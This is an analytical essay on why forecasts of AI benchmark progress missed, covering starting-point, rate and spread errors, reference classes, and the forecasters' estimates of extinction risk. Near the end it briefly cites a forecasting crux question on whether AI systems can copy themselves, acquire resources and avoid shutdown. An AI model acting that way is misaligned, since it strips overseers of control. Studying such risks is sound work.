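A starting-point error is forecasting from a score that another system has already beaten. A rate error is expecting too small or too large a gain. A spread error is giving a distribution so narrow that results fall outside its ranges more often than the forecaster's probabilities imply. The first two errors shift the median, but a spread error can occur even when the median is good.

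Forecasters who start from an outdated record nearly always start too low, because a record can only rise unless the organizers later disallow a score, as they did with o3's on SWE-bench Verified. A group that looked up scores carelessly would therefore underpredict future scores even if it judged the speed of progress perfectly.

Whether a miss counts as a starting-point error or a rate error can depend on the date. Minerva appeared nine months after Hypermind's first round closed, so those forecasters made a rate error on MATH. Anyone in the 2022 tournament who ignored Minerva after its publication made a starting-point error. The AI Digest respondents who answered before o3 are a borderline case. By the end of 2024, AI had already passed their median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Their starting score of 2% was correct when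 they answered, so the error was in the rate, but the forecasts they left unchanged soon had an outdated starting point too.

Some misses divide fairly cleanly between starting point and rate. In 2022 Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 5 points above the record of 67.5%, and it proved 13.9 points too low. Combining the strengths of two existing models already implied a score of 74.2%, and adding the same 5 points gives 79.2%. About half of the miss therefore came from the starting point and half from the rate.

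### The cases compared

In the table, "current" means that the forecasters probably had the right starting score, and "adequate" means that the results fell within a reasonable part of the forecast range. Both labels are judgments, because few forecasters recorded their starting score.

| Forecast | Time to result | Starting point | Rate of gain | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind 2021: MATH | 9 months | current | far too slow | too narrow |
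| Hypermind 2021: MMLU | 9 months | current | too slow | too narrow |
| Hypermind 2021: video, adversarial CIFAR-10 | 9 months | current | about right | adequate |
| Hypermind 2022: MATH | 10 months | current | slightly slow | adequate |
| Hypermind 2022: MMLU | 10 months | partly outdated | too slow | too narrow |
| Steinhardt and Metaculus 2022: MATH | 11 months | current | slightly fast | adequate |
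| Steinhardt and Metaculus 2022: MMLU | 11 months | current | slightly slow | adequate |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters' first stage: MATH | 2.5 years | outdated | unclear | too narrow |
| 2022 tournament, final stage: MATH, MMLU, QuALITY | 2 years | mostly current | too slow, superforecasters more so | adequate |
| 2022 tournament: olympiad gold | under 3 years | no earlier medal | too slow | too narrow for superforecasters |
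| 2022 tournament: hydrogen, air capture | 2 years | unclear | far too fast | unclear |
| Metaculus tournament: benchmarks | 6 months or more | unclear | too slow | unclear |
| Metaculus tournament: computing power | 6 months or more | unclear | too fast | unclear |
| AI Digest: RE-Bench, FrontierMath | 1 year | mixed | about right overall | adequate |
| AI Digest: OSWorld | 1 year | current | too slow | adequate |
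| AI Digest: Cybench | 1 year | outdated | too slow | slightly narrow |
| AI Digest: SWE-bench Verified | 1 year | too high for some | slightly fast | adequate |
| AI Digest: company revenue | 1 year | outdated | far too slow | too narrow |
| LEAP: FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 5 months | current | slightly slow | adequate |
| LEAP: FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 2.5 years | current | far too slow | no tails recorded |
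| LEAP: LiveCodeBench Pro | 1 year | unclear | too slow | no tails recorded |
| LEAP: METR 80% time horizon | 8 months | outdated within weeks | probably too slow | no tails recorded |
| LEAP: AI beating superforecasters | open date | current | probably too slow | unclear |
| Virology test | open date | probably outdated | unclear | unclear |

The most common error is assuming too slow a rate of progress. Most of the clear errors in spread date from 2021 and 2022, but this may not mean that forecasters improved. LEAP records only the middle half of each forecast distribution for its questions about test scores, which makes errors in spread harder to detect.

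### Repeating the last gain on MMLU and MATH

A natural fix for forecasting too slow a rate is to extend the past gain in log-odds, the scale on which a steady S-shaped curve becomes a straight line. The two Hypermind tests show how well this would have worked for June 2023.

The MMLU score rose from 43.9% to 67.5%. The log-odds of those scores are ln(0.439/0.561) = −0.25 and ln(0.675/0.325) = 0.73, a gain of 0.98. Adding the same gain to 0.73 gives 1.71, which corresponds to a score of 1/(1 + e^(−1.71)), or about 85%. The actual result was 86.4%, and Hypermind's median forecast was 72.5%.

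On MATH, the score rose from 6.9% to 50.3%, a gain of 2.61 in log-odds (from −2.60 to 0.01). Forecasting the same gain again gives log-odds of 2.63, or about 93%. The actual score was 69.6%, so that forecast was 24 points too high, while Hypermind's median of 64.1% was less than 6 points too low.

These calculations treat the past gain as one year's progress, but the scores were more than a year apart. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* dates the 6.9% score to 5 March 2021, almost 16 months before Minerva. It dates the GPT-3 model that scored 43.9% on MMLU to July 2020, about 20 months before Chinchilla. The table therefore also gives forecasts that scale each gain to the time that remained.

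| Forecast for 30 June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Whole past gain repeated, in log-odds | 93.3% | 84.6% |
| Whole past gain repeated, in percentage points | 93.7% | 91.1% |
| Past gain scaled to the time remaining, in log-odds | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Past gain scaled to the time remaining, in percentage points | 83.2% | 85.1% |
| Hypermind's median | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

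Steinhardt's straight-line figure for MATH was 85.1% rather than 83.2%, because he rounded the interval to 15 months. Using the records that stood on 30 June 2021 also gives equal intervals. MATH's record was still 6.9%, so the forecast stays at 93%. MMLU's was 48.9%, which gives a forecast of 82% when extrapolated in log-odds and 86% in percentage points.

All of these versions beat Hypermind on MMLU and lose to it on MATH. On MATH, the two scales give almost the same answer when the whole gain is repeated, because Minerva's score was almost exactly 50%, the midpoint of the S-curve. The old score was about 7%, so repeating the gain gives about 93% on either scale. Allowing for the S-shape could not correct the real problem, which was that Minerva had combined several improvements in one publication and the next year's gain was much smaller.

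Forecasters who extrapolated from the quiet year would also have guessed too low. MATH scores rose by only 0.82 in log-odds between June 2022 and June 2023. They rose by another 2.07 over the next eighteen months, and Barnett's stricter Metaculus question resolved at 94.8% at the start of 2025. At the quiet year's rate, the score would have reached about 89%. The yearly gains in log-odds for the three periods were roughly 2.0, 0.8 and 1.4.

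Hypermind's original forecasts for MATH rose from 12.7% in 2022 to 52% in 2025. That path accelerates in percentage points, but in log-odds it is a fairly steady 0.7 a year. The actual average from March 2021 to January 2025 was about 1.4. The crowd therefore seems to have expected about the right shape of growth at half the right speed, and to have been most wrong in the first year because so much of the gain came at once with Minerva.

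### Why the scale matters most at low scores

When a score p is small, its log-odds are close to ln p, so doubling the score adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, whether it goes from 1% to 2% or from 4% to 8%. A given gain in log-odds adds more percentage points the closer the score is to 50%. An increase of 0.1 adds about 10 × p(1 − p) points, which is 0.2 points at a score of 2%, 0.9 at 10% and 2.5 at 50%.

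Suppose the top score on a new test rises from 2% to 4% in a year. A forecaster who extrapolates the gain of 2 percentage points predicts 14% after five more years. One who extrapolates the gain of 0.71 in log-odds predicts about 60%. Todd lists extrapolating in percentage points among the causes of his early errors.

However, low scores are also where log-odds are most sensitive to small measurement errors. For example, LEAP gave its panelists two FrontierMath scores, about 1% in June 2024 and 19% in April 2025. Extending the log-odds trend from these scores gives about 77% for the end of 2025. Replacing the 1% with AI Digest's figure of 2% lowers that to about 65%. A straight line gives 33% or 34% with either starting score, much closer to the actual result of 40.7%.

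By September 2026 the log-odds line had become the more accurate of the two. It reached 98% and the straight line from 1% reached only about 50%, while the best reported score was 94%, almost certainly on the corrected version of the test. A forecaster using log-odds would have looked foolish at the end of 2025 and much better nine months later, because even the right scale can give the wrong date when the record is short and has large jumps.

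### What a wider distribution costs and saves

Neither scale reliably gives the right median, so the width of the distribution matters a good deal. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many of Hypermind's forecasters considered a MATH score above 20% by June 2022 extremely unlikely. Their median was 12.7%, only about 7 points lower, and one new method could raise scores on the test by much more than that.

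The cost of a badly chosen width is easy to work out for a bell curve under the logarithmic scoring rule. If results really vary around the median with standard deviation σ and the forecaster uses s instead, the average loss per question is

ln(s/σ) + (σ²/s² − 1)/2.

Making a forecast twice the right width worsens its score by an average of 0.32 per question, while making it half the right width worsens the score by 0.81. A forecaster unsure of the right width should therefore lean towards a wider one.

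Hypermind's record allows a rougher test using real misses. If the crowd's MMLU forecast for 2022 was a bell curve, its standard deviation must have been under 6.3 points, because the 10.4-point miss fell outside the 90% interval. The table shows how the score for each forecast would have changed with a standard deviation of 8 points instead of an assumed 4. Positive numbers mean the wider forecast did better.

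| Hypermind forecast | Miss in points | Change in score from 8 points instead of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Video, June 2022 | 2.3 | −0.57 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, June 2022 | 3.8 | −0.35 |
| MATH, June 2023 | 5.5 | +0.02 |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 10.4 | +1.84 |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 13.9 | +3.84 |
| MATH, June 2022 | 37.6 | +32.4 |

The wider forecast lost about half a point on each question when progress was ordinary. It gained far more on the large misses, and even without MATH in 2022 it finished 4.8 points ahead over the other five questions. These six results do little to settle what width to use, because three of them depended on the same surge in language models. The AI Digest survey shows the risk of making intervals too wide. Its 80% intervals contained the result 81% of the time on the five benchmarks, so a respondent who had doubled every interval because of the Hypermind results would probably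 have scored worse.

Doubling the forecast's width in percentage points would still have left the 2022 MATH score almost five standard deviations from the median. A bell curve in log-odds does much better, because it has a longer upper tail when scores are low. With a median of 12.7% and a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the 90% interval runs from 2.7% to 43%, and Minerva's 50.3% falls at about the 97th percentile. That would still have been a surprise, but a much smaller one. The standard deviation of 1 is a guess made with hindsight, and a forecaster in 2021 had little data to estimate it from.

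### Differences by horizon

An error in the starting point stays about the same size in log-odds however far ahead the forecast reaches, while an error in the assumed rate of progress grows every year. Checking the latest score therefore helps most on questions due in a few months, while the assumed rate matters most on questions due in several years.

LEAP's FrontierMath forecasts fit this pattern. In log-odds, the experts' medians rise by about 0.9 a year until the end of 2025, then by 0.5 and then 0.3. Holding the initial rate would have given about 74% for 2027 and 98% for 2030, compared with their medians of 55% and 75%. The experts' damping of the trend, which had a larger effect each year, could therefore explain both the small miss for 2025 and the very large ones later. Todd, who put 2030 at 97%, did not damp the long-run trend, but his 32% for the end of 2026 was far too low. Some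 flattening would have been reasonable if panelists had suspected that some problems were faulty and no system could answer them correctly, but the explanations Murphy and colleagues quote don't mention faulty problems.

Longer horizons did not always bring larger errors. Hypermind's worst miss was on a nine-month forecast, and the length of the horizon made no noticeable difference to accuracy in the Metaculus forecasts that Open Philanthropy (2023) reviewed. One publication can move a record by 43 points, so even short-range forecasts can miss by a lot.

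### Differences between experts and superforecasters

Sarma and colleagues conclude from Steinhardt's work that machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the finding that researchers improved rests partly on Steinhardt's own two forecasts, and the Hypermind entrants whom Sarma and colleagues call superforecasters were a crowd that anyone could join.

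The clearest comparison is the 2022 tournament, where experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to all four AI outcomes. *AI forecasting two years in* suggests that the experts had heard of Minerva sooner, so some of the gap may have come from different starting points. On FrontierMath, LEAP gave both groups the current score and their medians were similar, which would make sense if much of the experts' advantage had come from knowing recent results. But the superforecasters had also had three years of surprises to learn from, and LEAP's experts include economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists.

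Both groups gave low odds to an olympiad gold, and their forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro and for FrontierMath in 2027 were far too low. Both also expected too much of hydrogen and air capture, where the experts did worse. Neither group did badly on FrontierMath for the end of 2025.

Superforecasters expected AI to win on ForecastBench two years sooner than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* suggests that the earlier date will prove more accurate. The superforecasters were closer here because they expected faster change than the experts, but on hydrogen and air capture they were closer because they expected slower change.

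## Whether the errors show a fault in base-rate methods

A forecaster can start too low, expect too slow a gain or give too narrow a range because they used the method carelessly or because the method itself is flawed. We can tell which by asking what would have fixed the forecast. If a better reference class or a newer score would have been enough, people used the method badly. If careful forecasters using a sensible reference class and current scores would still have predicted too low, base-rate forecasting has a weakness wherever progress speeds up. More than one explanation can be true.

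### Whether AI has a reference class at all

The most sweeping criticism is that AI has no comparable past cases to count. Daniel Kokotajlo, now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, opens *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) by disputing a remark that people must rely on the outside view to understand a takeoff because nobody has ever seen one. A takeoff is a rapid rise in AI's abilities once it reaches general intelligence. Kokotajlo thinks the remark is exactly backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many earlier takeoffs to learn from.

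In an online exchange about the Hypermind forecasts, another critic went further and argued that reliable forecasting needs either a representative reference class or a model of the underlying causes. The critic said that AI's most dramatic stage has no such class, so anyone who applies one will be spectacularly wrong. A forecaster replied that benchmarks do have a reference class, since there have been enough of them to estimate when a new one will reach 50% or saturate. The critic agreed that this holds for a while, but expected trends to break once AI greatly speeds up its own development. They predicted more than two upward breaks as large as the change from a seven-month to a four-month doubling time, and at least twice as many upward breaks as downward ones. The forecasts made between 2021 and 2026 can do little to confirm this claim, because it is about a later period.

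In the cases so far, reasoning about causes did no better than starting from base rates. The LEAP panelists who doubted that language models could be creative enough for advanced mathematics and the AI Digest respondents who judged Cybench by the difficulty of its tasks were both reasoning about causes, and both groups forecast too low. Steinhardt's forecast for MATH in 2023 came close, but he used the recent pace of the scores as well as a list of possible improvements. To get MATH right in September 2021, a forecaster with a causal model would have had to guess that Google would combine new training text, step-by-step prompting and majority voting within nine months. At most, such a model could have justified a wide distribution, because few people had yet worked on the test.

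### Earlier benchmarks as the reference class

Evans accepted base rates, and had proposed a reference class made up of the gains on earlier benchmarks soon after their release. His example was LAMBADA. *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016) introduced 10,022 passages from novels, each about 75 words long, in which a system must supply the last word. That word is hard to guess without reading the whole passage. No language model tested in the paper got more than 1% right, so the 7.3% that Evans gave as the starting score probably came from a simple guessing rule.

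By 2020 the record on LAMBADA was about 68%, and some researchers had suggested that larger models were bringing diminishing returns on the test. GPT-3 then scored 86.4%, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). OpenAI's researchers had presented the passages as fill-in-the-blank questions to make clear that the answer was a single word. This format improved GPT-3's accuracy by 10% and lowered the smallest model's by almost 20%. A significant minority of the test seems to have been in GPT-3's training text, though OpenAI's analysis found that this hardly affected the score.

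| Stage | LAMBADA | Gain in log-odds | MATH | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First jump | 7.3% to 49%, within a year | 2.5 | 6.9% to 50.3%, about 16 months | 2.6 |
| Next stretch | 49% to about 68%, about three years | 0.8 | 50.3% to 69.6%, one year | 0.8 |
| After that | 68% to 86.4%, in one paper | 1.1 | 69.6% to 94.8%, 18 months | 2.1 |

Using LAMBADA as the only comparison would have improved the September 2021 forecast of MATH scores but worsened the July 2022 one. In 2021, a forecaster using it would have correctly expected a score near 50% by the following June. In 2022, the same method would have given an expected gain of about 0.27 in log-odds over the next year, or a score of 57% in June 2023. The result was 69.6%, and Hypermind's crowd had forecast 64.1%.

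Evans had asked for data on many benchmarks. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected such data for 3,765 tests of language and computer vision. They kept the tests with at least five record scores spread over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, and used an algorithm to group the curves by shape.

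| Shape of the record | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

More than one in five curves stayed nearly flat and then jumped, as MATH did. Anyone forecasting from this reference class should have assigned some probability to a jump, which makes the narrow forecasts of 2021 look worse.

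The data are less helpful for predicting when a burst will come. If a record lasts four years and a burst is equally likely at any point, the chance of one in a particular nine-month period is 22% × 0.75/4, or about 4%, which would make Hypermind's low odds for MATH look reasonable. Including curves that rise early would raise this figure by an unknown amount, because the curves are grouped by shape, not by points gained. A test whose record went from 85% to 90% in its first months and then stopped could be in the same group as one that went from 7% to 49%.

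The forecaster would also have to decide which benchmarks belong in the class. The 654 that Ott and colleagues could sort are about a sixth of the total, and they are the ones researchers kept using. Among language tests, large relative gains were slightly more common around 2018 and 2019, so a class of recent, popular language tests might have suggested somewhat faster progress than a class of all tests. The narrower class matches MATH and MMLU better, but nobody has calculated how much it would have raised the forecast.

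### What counts as an outside view

Kokotajlo's main complaint is that people now use "outside view" for too many methods besides counting similar cases. His examples include extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting whatever sounds like science fiction. Cotra's model of computing power appears on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. His rough impression is that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class. He worries that people trust the other methods because of the reputation of reference classes, and he recommends dropping the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the method used.

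A reviewer objected in a comment under the essay that people misuse many good words, and that asking what someone means is enough. Kokotajlo called this milder advice sensible but stood by his own. Another reader found the distinction useful because outside views are based on patterns and inside views on mechanisms.

The forecasts in this record support Kokotajlo on one point, since no-change rules and trend rules can both be called outside views but produced very different forecasts for MMLU. Even a single forecast can be hard to classify. Kokotajlo's outside list includes a trend, and his inside list includes a trend plus a reason for choosing it, so Steinhardt's July 2022 forecasts could fit either list.

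The distinction also applies to the rationales from the 2022 tournament. Teams that discounted fast progress because Kurzweil and other enthusiasts had been too optimistic were correcting for a bias. Kokotajlo accepts that this can be valid, but points out that people choose the size of the correction by intuition and tend to ignore biases in the other direction. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, recalled that many others suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He could see why, because someone who followed AI through headlines would have seen 75 years of overstatement.

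Of the cases on record, the one McCluskey describes comes closest to a base rate doing harm. The superforecasters had a real class of past cases, but it consisted of predictions about AI in general. Those predictions are little help in forecasting scores on a school mathematics test unless one also assumes that every sort of optimism about AI deserves the same discount. They also don't show how large the discount should be.

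### Effort, information and the experts' errors

Some of the misses came from outdated scores, and up-to-date scores would have reduced those errors under any method. They would not have helped Hypermind's entrants on MATH in 2021 or the LEAP panelists on FrontierMath for 2027, who probably had current scores and still made forecasts that were far too low.

The forecasters' effort is harder to judge. Participants in the 2022 tournament had plenty of time, but some later described uneven work. One thought that only about a third of their group had joined the discussion. Another remembered people who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050. McCluskey wrote that the debate covered 59 questions, that the organizers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15, and that he would have preferred a few central ones. A question about MATH may therefore have received little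 time from any one person. But these recollections come from a few people who had seen the results, and a few careless answers do not change a group's median much. Samotsvety's forecasts were also far too low, although its forecasters were well paid.

AI experts also underpredicted progress. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the tournament's median dates for a first AI gold medal at the mathematics olympiad as 2030 for experts and 2035 for superforecasters. AI reached that level in 2025. If starting from base rates had caused the whole error, people chosen for their knowledge of AI should have avoided it.

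This argument is a weaker defense of base-rate methods than it seems, because nobody recorded how the experts made their forecasts. They may also have used base rates, or habitually forecast less change than the trend implied, as ordinary people do in laboratory experiments. The gap between the experts and the superforecasters is also consistent with a fault that affects superforecasters more, although the two groups' similar medians on LEAP's FrontierMath questions count somewhat against this. Because the experts made the same error, it must have some cause other than forecasting training, but the training could still have made it worse.

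### Why expecting little change pays

Superforecasters have good reason to lean toward slow change, because most things that tournaments ask about do change slowly. In the 2022 tournament, this lean made their forecasts on hydrogen and air capture more accurate than the experts' forecasts. Individual forecasters could not beat simple rules that assumed no change or a steady trend.

Starting from base rates can produce large misses even when the forecaster makes no error. If one question in ten concerns something that is about to take off, and the forecaster can't tell which, then a 10% forecast on every question is exactly right. Its average Brier score is 0.18, where lower is better, compared with 0.20 for forecasts of 20% and 0.50 for forecasts of 50%. A reviewer who later looks only at the things that took off will find that this calibrated forecaster gave each of them 10%. The superforecasters'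 average for the four AI outcomes was 9.7%.

If all 38 resolved questions had asked for a quantity, a calibrated forecaster would expect about four results in the top tenth of the forecast distributions. For the superforecasters, three of the four AI outcomes probably landed there. Three such results among 38 questions would not be alarming, but the concern is that all three were about AI.

This defence depends on forecasters being unable to tell which questions are likely to see fast change. By October 2022 they could, to some extent. Scores on GLUE, SuperGLUE and LAMBADA had all risen quickly, and Minerva had just shown that scores on MATH could too, so forecasters had reason to expect faster change on a language benchmark than on nuclear weapons. The low rate of change across all subjects is a poor base rate for a subject with a known record of fast change. The defence explains why good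 forecasters lean toward slow change and why tournaments reward it, but the success of that habit on questions about bioweapons does not help someone who wants to know what AI will do.

### Why many missed questions are little evidence

Progress in language models drove the results on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the olympiad, so the forecasting errors on them are partly one error counted several times.

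If n errors each have a correlation of ρ with every other, their average is about as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent errors. With ρ at 0.7, the four outcomes are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, and twelve would be equivalent to only about 1.4, so we would learn almost nothing new about the forecasters by adding more language-model benchmarks. With ρ at 0.3, four outcomes are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones and twelve to 2.8. These values of ρ are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the correlation between these forecasting errors. Some of the misses are the same result counted more than once, because Hypermind, Metaculus and the 2022 tournament all asked about MATH and MMLU.

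The limits on possible scores also partly explain why the large misses were underpredictions. When Hypermind's crowd forecast 12.7% for MATH, the record was 6.9%. Since a record can't normally fall, the forecast could be at most 5.8 points too high but up to 87.3 points too low. The largest errors on new, hard tests will therefore be mostly underpredictions, even if the forecasters are well calibrated. Counting how often results exceed the median forecast avoids this problem. Results on benchmark questions usually did exceed it, so there still appears to be a bias, but a smaller one than the sizes of the misses suggest.

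Benchmarks are not a random sample of AI tasks. Researchers build them to leave room for improvement, as the 1% scores on LAMBADA show, and organizers of forecasting contests choose the ones that people in AI care about. Companies also work hardest on those. Ott and colleagues found that about half of their benchmarks had results reported on fewer than three dates, and that for language datasets first used in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. Contest organizers don't ask forecasters about the neglected half. If a contest drew its benchmarks at random, many would probably show no new record by the deadline, and a forecaster who had learned from MATH to expect rapid gains would predict scores that were too high.

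No study has randomly assigned people to forecast AI with or without base rates. The Good Judgment Project's training experiment assigned people at random, but its questions were geopolitical, and the course taught several principles at once. In every comparison of AI forecasters, the groups therefore also differed in what they knew, how long they worked and whom they talked to.

### Short-run accuracy and estimates of extinction risk

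Some people hope to use these scored forecasts to decide whose forecasts to trust on far larger questions. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The experts had predicted the AI benchmark scores more accurately than the superforecasters, which might seem to favor the experts' higher estimates.

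However, the Forecasting Research Institute found near-zero correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risks, and none was statistically significant.

The test is only limited evidence that forecasters' accuracy is unrelated to their views on AI risk. With 169 participants, a measured correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. Noise in the accuracy scores also shrinks the measured correlation, multiplying it by the square root of the scores' reliability, the share of their variation that reflects real skill. If only a quarter of the variation reflects skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15. Thirty-eight questions, many of them about unlikely events, may well measure skill that poorly. Most of the questions also had nothing to do with AI, so the test can't rule out a link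 between accuracy on AI questions and views on AI risk.

Even fully correcting the superforecasters' views on AI progress would not have raised their estimate of extinction risk to the experts' level. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% assuming general AI arrives by 2070. So on the group's own figures, someone who became certain that general AI would arrive by 2070 would still put the risk at a third of the experts' 3%.

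### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

To find out what else divided the two sides, the institute then ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find the evidence that would settle their dispute. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants to consider whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject.

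The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The skeptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Several of those who changed their forecasts gave new regulation or public attention as the reason. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have made them agree.

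Both sides began with something like a base rate. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction very unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived, especially the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans came. Neither is a clean reference class. The record of slow change comes from a world without machines smarter than people, and whether that will remain true is in dispute. Extinction looks much less common if the class includes all the species that survived humans, because large mammals were especially likely to die out. Learning more about how often other species had gone extinct after humans arose led one concerned participant to lower their forecast.

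The groups also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without help. In one typical pair, the skeptic was at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%. A positive finding would have moved them to 0.22% and 30.5%, widening the gap, and a negative one to about 0.2% and 19.4%. On average, weighted by how likely the two thought each answer was, learning the answer would have closed the gap by about one percentage point. Questions about progress in AI capabilities generally did worse. One about AI solving new mathematics problems would have left the median pair slightly further apart.

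The missed benchmarks have limited implications for long-range risk. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. Forecasters who learned from MATH and the olympiad to expect faster progress would expect this sooner, but both groups already thought it would probably happen this century. They disagreed about what would happen afterward. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. The groups gave similar chances of a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics.

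The benchmark record bears most directly on the 405-year gap, because the skeptics' date assumes a long delay between machines that outperform people at most cognitive work and machines that hold more power than people. Forecasters who underestimated progress on most of the AI benchmarks they were asked about have some reason to doubt their expectation of long delays. But the same forecasters overestimated progress on hydrogen and air capture, and power depends on physical and political changes at least as much as on test scores.

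There is little evidence on the accuracy of very long forecasts, since most research on forecasting covers questions that settle within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study by Tetlock and others in which experts beat simple extrapolation of base rates over 25 years on some slow-moving political questions, though the experts were much less accurate over 25 years than over two. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses in forecasting general AI. More forecasts will resolve in 2030, including a tournament question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far a group that proves right about 2030 should be trusted about 2100.
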